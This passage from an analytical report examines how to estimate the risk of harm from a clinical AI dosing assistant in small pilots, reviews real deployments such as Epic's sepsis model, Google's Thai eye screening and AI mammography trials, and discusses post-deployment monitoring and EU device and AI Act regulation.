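Nobody has published a value of ρ for harm from AI advice, so 0.05 is an assumption. That value is plausible for prescribing. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* (Knox and Chondros, 2004) gives 0.056 for whether an Australian GP prescribed any medication and 0.028 for whether the GP ordered a scan. Many other outcomes vary less between doctors. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) gives a median of 0.010 for 1,039 variables.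 With that value, the limit for ten doctors would be 1.8%.

The correction is also rough, because statisticians devised it for averages, not for a count of zero. A more detailed model, in which each doctor has their own harm rate, gives about 2.1% for the ten doctors and 4% for the two consultants, both still well above 1.5%.

One unusual doctor can matter a great deal. Knox and Chondros removed one of 1,047 GPs from the Australian data, a doctor who dealt with blood disorders in more than half of their own visits, and ρ for those disorders fell from 0.027 to 0.011. A pilot with two consultants will probably not include the one doctor in the hospital who accepts every suggestion the AI makes.

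Adding doctors to a pilot helps more than adding patients per doctor. In an example from Killip and colleagues, a study with four physicians needs 320 patients, but one with 16 needs only 160. If 50 doctors used the assistant for four patients each, the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about 1.7%. For safety, though, a cautious team wants a few well-trained users whom a pharmacist can monitor.

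Uses can also depend on each other because they share the same software. If the laboratory connection fails one morning, the assistant may give every patient on the ward a dose based on old kidney values. A fault that occurs twice a year will probably not happen during a six-week pilot, however many patients the pilot includes.

### Splitting harm into three rates

Harm rarely occurs in small pilots, but a team can estimate the likelihood of each step that leads to it. The assistant has to make an error, the doctor has to follow it, and the patient has to be harmed as a result.

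| Rate | Meaning | Where an estimate can come from | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of uses with a dangerous suggestion | Silent trial | 2% |
| Acceptance rate | Share of dangerous suggestions that doctors follow | Simulated round with seeded errors; supervised live pilot, from a handful of real errors | 30% |
| Injury rate | Share of followed errors that harm the patient | No pilot; studies of past dosing errors, incident reports, expert judgement | 10% |

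The percentages are invented. Multiplying them gives 2% × 30% × 10% = 0.06%, or 6 harms in 10,000 uses. At 50,000 uses a year, that is 30 harmed patients.

The advantage is that errors and acceptances are common enough to count. It would take about 5,000 live uses without harm to show directly that the harm rate is no higher than 6 in 10,000. A silent trial of the same size would put no patient at risk and would produce about 100 dangerous suggestions, enough to estimate the error rate at between 1.6% and 2.4%.

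The acceptance rate is much less certain. If 16 doctors in a simulated round each meet two seeded errors and together follow 10 of the 32, the true rate could be between about 16% and 50%. With the other two rates unchanged, that gives 16 to 50 harms a year. The choice of errors matters at least as much as the number of doctors, as the contrast between the London simulation and the mammogram experiment showed.

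The injury rate is the hardest to measure. In a silent trial nobody follows the advice, in a simulation there is no patient to injure, and in a supervised pilot the pharmacist is there to stop a harmful order. The best evidence is often indirect, such as how often patients bled after ordinary overdoses of the same drug.

Omissions do not fit the scheme easily. If the assistant overlooks a dangerous dose, a doctor who "follows" it overlooks the dose too. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A simulated round that plants only wrong suggestions does not measure these errors, so the team should also include cases in which the assistant fails to mention a real problem.

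Quigley and colleagues warn that multiplying the upper limits of all three rates compounds the pessimism. The product describes a case in which all three estimates were far too low, and that is much less likely than one chance in twenty. It is better to vary one rate at a time and see which affects the result most.

### Real figures from Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) has data on all three rates for an earlier version of Penda's tool. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from the summer of 2024 in which a clinician had asked the tool for advice. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, an error rate of 7.8%. Clinicians followed it fully in 25 of those visits and partly in 42, an acceptance rate of 58%. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

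The injury rate is therefore 0 out of 67, with an upper limit of about 4.5%. Multiplying the three factors gives a limit of 0.2%, or about 100 harms in 50,000 uses. Applying the rule of three directly to the 1,469 visits gives the same limit. Splitting the harm rate into factors helps only when outside evidence, rather than data from the same few patients, narrows the injury rate.

The 58% is also hard to interpret. The researchers later audited the cases that reviewers had marked as major concerns and found that in most of them the tool had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. When the tool endorses a mistake and the clinician changes nothing, the clinician appears to have followed bad advice, but might have done the same without the tool.

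### Why multiplying averages can mislead

The calculation that gave 30 harms a year treats all errors as alike. Suppose instead, again with illustrative figures, that half are obvious, such as a tenfold overdose, and half are subtle, such as a dose 40% too high for the patient's kidneys. Doctors follow 10% of the obvious errors, and 5% of those they follow cause harm. They follow 50% of the subtle ones, and 15% of those they follow cause harm. The simple averages are still 30% and 10%.

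| In 50,000 uses | Errors | Followed | Caught | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 500 | 50 | 450 | 2.5 |
| Subtle errors | 500 | 250 | 250 | 37.5 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 40 |

The true figure is 40 harms a year, or 8 in 10,000, a third more than the estimate from multiplying two averages. That estimate is too low because the errors that doctors miss also do more damage. The calculation should use the injury rate among errors that doctors followed, which is 40 out of 300, or 13.3%.

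The mistake grows if the simulation contains only one kind of error. A manufacturer that planted only obvious errors would measure an acceptance rate of 10%, combine it with an injury rate of 5%, and predict five harms a year instead of 40. It can avoid this by sorting the errors from the silent trial by type, planting each type in the simulation, and adding up the harms estimated for each. Patients need to be sorted in the same way, because the assistant may well make more mistakes with frail patients whose records are long and confusing, and a wrong dose is more likely to hurt them.

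### Near misses

Near misses, errors that someone caught in time, are common enough for a small pilot to learn from. In the Kenyan review, 48 visits were near misses in which clinicians did not act on harmful advice, and there were no known injuries.

Near misses are most useful in a supervised pilot. If the pharmacist stops nine out of ten dangerous orders, a harm-free pilot shows that the doctor, the assistant and the pharmacist are safe together. To learn how safe the assistant would be without the pharmacist, the team should count every order the pharmacist stopped as one that would have gone through.

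The number of near misses, however, is a poor guide to the number of injuries. In the illustration, obvious errors cause 450 of the 700 near misses, but subtle errors cause nearly all the harm. A manufacturer that used its near-miss log to eliminate every obvious error would cut near misses by almost two thirds but harms by only about 6%.

The number of near misses recorded also depends on how carefully people check. A tired pharmacist records fewer than an alert one, so the number may fall because the assistant has improved or because the checks have become worse. An independent reviewer can tell these apart by rereading a random sample of the orders that nobody questioned.

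### Harm as experts judge it

When harm is too rare to measure directly, researchers often ask experts which advice could have caused it. Wu and colleagues had 29 specialists and other physicians rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases, then compared AI systems' answers with these ratings. Depending on the system, the answers contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending no action would have been such an error in 37% of cases.

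These figures suggest that the illustration's 2% error rate may be too low for hard cases. But they measure potential harm, and the share of such errors that would injure someone is still unknown. Wu and colleagues are right that reviewing samples of AI answers cannot systematically detect rare, severe failures. The same limit partly applies to their own test, because its 1,100 tasks are 100 cases and variations on them. The test will miss a failure that needs an unusual combination of drugs unless one of the 100 patients takes that combination.

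Experts also disagree with each other and sometimes contradict themselves. In the Kenyan review, one evaluator raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns, and the later audit found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement. The reviewers rated all but 14 of the 1,469 responses as fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, yet they found potentially harmful advice in 115. At least 101 responses therefore fell into both groups, so the error rate depends heavily on which question the reviewers answer.

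The most serious weakness, as in Penda's first study, is that experts usually judge from written notes, which an AI system can improve without improving the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this in two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A doctor examined the same patients independently and treated them, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The doctor later rated both versions of each plan without knowing which was which. Academic physicians rated a sample using only the notes.

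The academics preferred the assisted plans. In the 491 visits where the blinding worked, the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results were consistent with the doctors' assessment. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more such tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more disease. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

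A reviewer who has only the notes cannot know what the health worker failed to ask or write down. If a patient has stopped drinking and nobody has recorded it, two pharmacists reading charts may approve a dose from the ward-round assistant that a colleague at the bedside would reject. The design from Nigeria would suit the ward quite well. A doctor who is not treating the patient works with the assistant, while the treating doctor decides without it and then judges both plans.

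Laboratory results, such as a count of patients whose blood-thinner level is too high, depend less on opinion than the judgments of either kind of expert. But most patients with a high level never bleed, so the team still needs the injury rate among them to estimate how many are harmed.

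## Do pilot results hold up in routine care?

Early results for clinical AI have held up well in breast screening and badly in sepsis prediction. Where later results were worse, it was often because the developers had defined a correct answer differently, the system received poorer images than in testing, or people used it in ways nobody had tried. A plain software fault was seldom the cause.

### The Epic sepsis model

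Epic Systems sells electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

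Researchers in Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It also added little to what doctors were already doing, since only 183 of the patients it identified, 7% of all those with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time.

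In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practice varies between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

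The ward-round assistant could fail in the same way if its developer counted a suggestion as correct whenever it matched the order a doctor placed last year. The developer might even count a suggestion as correct when the assistant had taken it from a note in which the doctor had already announced the change.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals train on their own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It also uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 stays in four American health systems, right after each had switched it on. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old version, running silently on the same patients, scored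 between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the developer's result held up.

The average hides large differences between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Most alerts are still false. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

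Two features of the study make the model look better. It leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, and they made up 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Doctors could also see the alerts, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues point out that the number of sepsis cases did not rise, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

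In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google built a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and it matched specialists on past photographs. In 2020, Google researchers led by Emma Beede described nurses' use of it in eleven Thai clinics, which had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting weeks for an answer. The system could reply within minutes, but in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor in quality to judge.

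Many clinics took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, so the pictures came out dim. The system rejected them, as designed, because a guess might miss disease. But a rejection meant the patient had to see a specialist, sometimes far away, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed the results. A test on past photographs could not reveal these problems, because its pictures were good enough to use and nobody had to travel.

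The system did better in a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022. Among about 7,650 patients, it was right about sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases, compared with 93.5% for specialists. The early problems therefore came mostly from rooms, cameras and referral rules, and did not show that the software judged usable pictures badly.

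The system has had CE marking in class IIa since 2018. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) listed it under the name ARDA and found no published evidence on it from after market entry. They reviewed 36 approved devices that analyse eye images and counted 131 clinical studies. The software's output affected care in only 11 of these studies, and three of those 11 used data from routine care after deployment. Seven of the 36 devices had no published evidence of how well they worked.

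### Members of the public with a chatbot

An Oxford study directly tested whether a simulation predicts what people do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache. Each participant chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

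The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Then they replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and consulted the same three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

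People without a model were more likely to name a relevant condition than people with one, and they chose the right level of care about as often.

In the chats, information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 chats that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all chats, about twice as often as participants put one in their answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of which were relevant, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right one. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

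The simulated users did better than people and mostly struggled with different scenarios, so a hospital could not easily allow for the gap. Their scores only weakly predicted human scores for choosing the level of care, and did not predict them at all for naming conditions. The simulated users were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

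*Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compared human and simulated users of AI agents, also found that the simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and were polite about twice as often. Instructing the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences.

The Oxford models date from 2024, and newer ones would certainly do better without a human user. It is less clear that people would get more out of them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, and found that their failures in judging urgency depended partly on whether the prompt resembled an exam or a patient's message. Researchers wrote those messages, so the study does not show what a worried person would type. The Oxford participants were not worried either, because none of them had the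 symptoms.

Doctors normally do the work that the participants struggled with. In a 1975 study described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the referral letter and the conversation with the patient were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. Unlike a chatbot that talks to patients, the ward-round assistant benefits from this work because it reads notes that doctors and nurses have already written.

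The Oxford result therefore counts most against tests in which one language model interviews another, like the one with the AI audiologist. It applies less to simulated rounds, where real doctors respond to the advice. Nobody may plant errors on a ward, so the closest test for doctors is to count how often they follow the assistant's real mistakes in routine use and compare that with the rate in the simulated round.

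### Doctors who get used to AI

A short pilot cannot show how years of use affect a doctor's own skills. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues raised this question about colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but some examinations still took place without it. The study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

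The share of unassisted examinations in which the doctor found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that he was surprised and suspected over-reliance on AI was part of the reason.

The study was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a seasonal change or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. However, the fall is more worrying because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before.

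A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after it was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, hardly any of the gain remained.

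Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegians worked without it after it was permanently removed. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss, because its uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

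Withdrawing a system can also show that staff have come to depend on it. A district hospital in south-west London used AI to pick out urgent chest X-rays, and the average wait from an abnormal X-ray to a CT scan fell from about six days to three and a half. The hospital withdrew the tool in 2025 when the money ran out. Some trainee radiologists then no longer felt confident reporting X-rays without it, Susan Shelmerdine told a congress in Vienna, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*. The radiographers, who had taken on extra work explaining findings to patients and arranging scans, were relieved. This is one speaker's account of one hospital, but it points to a risk that would not have time to develop in a six-week pilot.

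The equivalent risk with the ward-round assistant is that a junior doctor never has to work out a drug dose adjusted for kidney function, and the hospital would notice this on the first morning the system was down.

### New patients, new equipment and new versions

Patients, equipment and software also change after a pilot ends. When a hospital buys a new scanner, opens a dialysis unit or changes the units its laboratory reports in, the system receives data that differ from the pilot data. Hospitals in four health systems ran the same Epic product, and each had adapted it to its own patients, so the spread in their results gives an idea of how much such differences matter.

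A manufacturer's update can help some patients but not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a certified program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Among interval cancers, which screening misses and which turn up before the next appointment, the newer version gave the top score to 44.5% and the older one to 45.0%.

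A new language model could change the assistant far more than this, in ways nobody would think to look for. After every update, the manufacturer can rerun a fixed set of old charts, including every chart that has caused trouble. It can also run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks before doctors see its output. The hospitals in the Epic study did this in reverse, keeping the old model running in the background after the new one took over.

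### Breast screening, where early results held up

The largest studies of certified AI in routine care are in breast screening. MASAI was a randomised trial in Sweden, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives its final results. PRAIM was an observational study of 12 screening sites in Germany that made AI available, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes its results. The MASAI detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

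| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818, of whom 260,739 in the AI group |
| Who got AI | Decided by chance | Radiologists chose for each examination |
| What the AI did | Sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious spots | Labelled some mammograms normal and warned when a radiologist passed a suspicious one |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment |
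| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not reported |

Earlier MASAI analyses showed that AI-supported screening detected more cancers with 44% less reading work for radiologists. It was still unclear whether sending most mammograms to a single reader would mean more cancers were missed. To find out, the researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening and count the interval cancers.

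Only about 175 interval cancers occurred among more than 100,000 women, roughly 82 with AI and 93 without, so the difference could be chance. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, since the uncertainty range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. At the upper end of that range, AI would cause about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. Showing that AI reduces interval cancers would take a much larger trial, and showing any effect on deaths would take years more.

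Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. About two thirds of that gain comes from the extra cancers found, and in this calculation cancers that would never have harmed the woman count as much as dangerous ones. Most of the extra cancers in MASAI were small but invasive, which suggests many were worth finding.

PRAIM is weaker evidence despite its size. Radiologists tended to use the AI viewer on mammograms that the software had labelled normal, so the two groups were not directly comparable. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group. They also recalled more women in the AI group, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. After the researchers adjusted for the software's label and for which radiologists did the reading, the gain in cancers detected more than doubled and the extra recalls disappeared.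 The adjustment is reasonable, and there was almost no effect in a check where none was expected. Still, a result that depends this much on adjustment is less secure than a randomised one. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara, which makes the software.

More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were at the earliest stage, confined to the milk ducts, and some cancers at this stage never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance.

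PRAIM does show in detail how radiologists used the AI. The software warned them about 2,233 mammograms they had judged unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. A cancer wrongly labelled normal therefore got about half the reading time, and only a count of interval cancers could show how often this led to a missed diagnosis.

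Breast screening probably suits AI better than ward rounds do. The images are similar, the question is always the same, and a radiologist still looked at every mammogram in both studies. Screening programmes also follow women for years, so researchers eventually learn who had cancer, whereas nobody follows ward patients for two years to check whether a single dose was right.

### How rarely researchers take the later steps

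Studies of this size are rare for any clinical AI, and very few test language models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records on language models in medicine, published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 296, or 2.5%, had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, including 84 randomised trials. The total includes reviews and commentaries, so the share among actual experiments is higher, but still small.

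The systems that leave the most to AI have some of the least evidence behind them. Seven of 678 records on clinical agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, met the standard.

The trials also tend to test old models. The median randomised trial studied a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint studied one released three months earlier. This gap seems to come mainly from the choice of model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, and that trials of current families were no further behind than other studies. Only 22 trials tested current families, however, so the length of trials may also contribute to the gap.

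Half of the randomised trials did not specify which version of the model they tested. A hospital reading such a trial cannot tell whether the product on offer contains the same model, and the manufacturer may not be able to either.

### What monitoring after deployment can find

Monitoring means collecting data on a system for as long as hospitals use it. Kicky van Leeuwen told the Vienna congress that hospitals invest heavily in testing a system before it goes live, but that its environment keeps changing afterwards. She recommended tracking how often the system is available, how fast it responds, whether its output drifts, how long reports take, how well it fits the work and how many staff use it, and monitoring more closely where the clinical risk is higher.

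Its first advantage is that it covers many hospitals. If the ward-round assistant harmed 30 patients a year, as in the earlier illustration, and 25 hospitals used it, each would see only about one case a year, which would look like an ordinary accident. The pattern becomes visible only when someone combines the reports. The manufacturer is the natural party to do this, since it already has to collect data on its device in use.

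Monitoring can also catch gradual change, if the sample is large enough. Suppose a pharmacist rereads 100 random suggestions a month, and the share of dangerous ones doubles from 2% to 4%. The pharmacist would expect to find four dangerous suggestions a month instead of two, but even if the system hadn't changed, the sample would contain four or more in about one month in seven. Over six months the expected total is 24 instead of 12, and an unchanged system would be very unlikely to produce 24. A hospital that wants to detect the change sooner needs to have more suggestions reread each month.

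Counting outcomes alone can mislead, because the system's advice changes what doctors do and therefore what the records show. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the assistant's output for a random tenth of patients while still recording it, as Penda Health did for half of its clinicians in Nairobi. The hospital can then compare the two groups to see whether the assistant still helps. Treating some patients without the assistant also keeps doctors in practice, and a fall in the quality of their unassisted prescribing would be an early sign of lost skills.

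All of this depends on records that some hospitals do not keep. Under rules like those in Bonn, nobody could see that one doctor had stopped rejecting suggestions. Before the assistant goes live, a hospital would need to agree with its works council and data protection officer on which records to keep and who may read them.

Monitoring finds a fault only after the system has been used on patients, so it cannot replace testing beforehand. It also helps only if someone acts on the result. Michigan's figures on the Epic model were public in 2021, but many hospitals kept using the old version.

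## Are the rules the main obstacle, and should they be loosened?

The MDR keeps the ward-round assistant out of routine care in December 2026. It is much less of an obstacle for clinical AI that already has CE marking, which hospitals are often slow to adopt because of old computer systems, running costs, unclear liability and thin evidence of benefit. Most of the political argument is about AI Act duties that do not apply yet. Loosening those duties would not bring the assistant to patients any sooner, because it would still need its MDR certificate.

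### What hospitals and governments name as obstacles

*Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (Carra, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lausanne University Hospital decided between possible uses of language models. Thirty people, including clinicians, nursing and medical directors, patient advocates, lawyers and engineers, met monthly for six months. They chose seven uses and ranked them on six criteria. Switzerland is outside the EU, but its device rules closely follow the MDR.

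A chatbot to support clinical decisions, the use closest to the ward-round assistant, came first in the initial survey but dropped to fourth after the group discussed each use in detail. Participants ranked it best of the seven for quality of care and worst for safety. The joint winners were a tool that sorts incident reports and one that rewrites discharge documents in language patients can understand.

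Carra and colleagues conclude that regulation and infrastructure severely limit what the hospital can introduce now. Medical device law covers a product's whole development, and the developer of a general language model probably did not follow it. Sending patient notes to an outside company is also difficult because no software removes patients' identities reliably enough. For one public collection of chest X-ray reports, up to 30 people had to check more than 850,000 pieces of text. Running the model inside the hospital avoids the transfer, but the researchers estimate that the hardware for a 65-billion-parameter model would cost $60,000 or more.

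The hardware obstacle has shrunk since then. The tumour board in Mainz tested models that run on a laptop, and Bonn gave its whole hospital a model on its own server. Carra and colleagues also list hallucinations and bias, but these are faults in the product that changing the law would not remove. The study cannot show which obstacle matters most, because participants ranked uses, not obstacles, and they were volunteers who probably liked the technology more than their colleagues did. Even this group grew more cautious about the decision chatbot after discussing it.

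The European office of the World Health Organization published a survey in November 2025 that 50 of the region's 53 countries had answered. Countries named legal uncertainty more often than any other barrier to AI in health care. It was named by 43 countries, while 39 named cost. Only four had liability standards for AI in health.

The survey is weak evidence against EU law in particular. The EU has 27 members, so at least 16 of the 43 countries surveyed are outside it, and only a few of those apply the MDR. Uncertainty is also a different complaint from strictness. If a ministry doesn't know who pays when an AI system harms a patient, repealing duties does not resolve that.

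According to MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), a position paper from the industry association, about 60% of manufacturers call administrative burden and the cost of approval the most important barrier to bringing innovative devices to the EU. One in three now gives the EU a lower priority for first approval. These figures cover the whole industry, from catheters to software, and come from companies that would gain from lighter rules. They are still consistent with the Commission's own evaluation, which found that the device rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service.

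### A product withheld from Europe

OpenEvidence, an American service that answers doctors' clinical questions with a language model, is the best-known case of a product that Europeans cannot get. About 42% of US physicians reportedly use it. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026) reports that it has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026 because the AI Act classes it as high-risk and the company says it cannot realistically meet the resulting duties. The article paraphrases the company rather than quoting it.

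This is a weak legal explanation, because none of the AI Act's high-risk duties applied in April 2026, and those for medical devices were more than a year away. If the service only searches the literature, it may not be a medical device at all. If it takes a patient's details and recommends a treatment, it would have needed CE marking under the MDR long before the AI Act existed.

The AI Act may still have influenced the decision. A company that expects to need documentation, a notified body and a European legal team within a year or two may decide the market isn't worth it, particularly if its income comes mainly from advertising to American doctors. If the service returned now that the duties have moved to August 2028, that would support the company's explanation.

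ICT&health also describes delays that the law does not require. AI scribes, which write up a consultation from a recording, may count as low-risk administrative software, but many hospitals and practices put off using them to avoid regulatory uncertainty. Clear guidance on which products count as low-risk would help these hospitals and practices more than lighter duties for higher-risk products.

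### Certified AI that hospitals struggle to use

Hospitals in England were slow to adopt AI even when certification and money were in place. NHS England gave 66 hospital trusts £21 million to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans, and researchers at University College London followed the rollout. Contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, a year and a half after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients. The reasons included old and varied IT systems, staff with little time for the project, and senior clinicians' doubts about the tools.

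The ward-round assistant would still face the same difficulties once certified. It has to read notes, laboratory results and the drug chart, which many hospitals keep in different systems. It also needs funding every year, and the south-west London hospital gave up its X-ray tool in 2025 because the money ran out.

Liability worries doctors for a different reason. Carra and colleagues observe that proposals for managing the risks of medical language models rely on training users and then holding them responsible, which assumes that users can spot subtle errors. The seeded-error experiments with mammograms and with ChatGPT suggest that they often can't. Member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, which makes it easier for a patient to claim against the manufacturer. It does not settle whether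 a doctor was negligent to follow the assistant's advice, or to ignore it.

Weak evidence of benefit also gives hospitals a good reason to wait. In 2021 Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues examined 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them. The research on only 18 went beyond accuracy to possible effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. Looser rules would give hospitals less information to go on when deciding whether to buy such products.

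### Doctors who use chatbots anyway

Strict rules for specialised systems may push doctors towards general chatbots, which no regulator has assessed for medical use. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners in early 2024 and found that 20% had used generative AI in their clinical work, most often ChatGPT. Of the 160 who said what they used it for, 47 had written up appointments with it and 45 had asked it to suggest diagnoses. Those 45 are about one in twenty of all those surveyed, a share that is probably much higher by now.

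Usage figures do not show that doctors use general chatbots because certified tools are scarce. A doctor may prefer a chatbot because it is free, already on their phone and able to answer any question, and those reasons would remain if a certified dosing assistant were available. OpenEvidence's withdrawal in April 2026 would have allowed a test if someone had surveyed European doctors about their use of general chatbots before and after it.

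As a rough calculation, suppose a general chatbot were three times as dangerous as the assistant for the same task. Rules that kept the assistant away from doctors would then cause more harm from AI advice than they prevented if doctors took more than a third of the questions they would have asked it to the chatbot instead, and less if they took under a third.

The factor of three is invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm that a good assistant would prevent. Counting that prevented harm would favour admitting the assistant earlier. Even so, a third of all dosing questions is far more than the surveys suggest. The argument gets stronger as chatbot use grows, and much stronger if good evidence supports the specialised assistant.

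Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation at TU Dresden, draws a different conclusion from the same problem. He and his colleagues argued in a 2023 Nature Medicine article that chatbots used for medical purposes need approval as medical devices. On this view, the authorities should enforce the existing rules against general chatbots that in practice give medical advice. That would treat both kinds of product alike, but it is hard because the developer can say its chatbot has no medical purpose. It would also leave doctors without either tool until one was certified.

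### How the EU tried to move AI devices out of the AI Act

The MDR is in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws to which the high-risk duties apply directly. For products covered by Section B, such as aircraft and cars, the EU writes AI requirements into each sector's own law instead. The Commission proposed moving the MDR to Section B on 16 December 2025, as part of a wider reform of device law.

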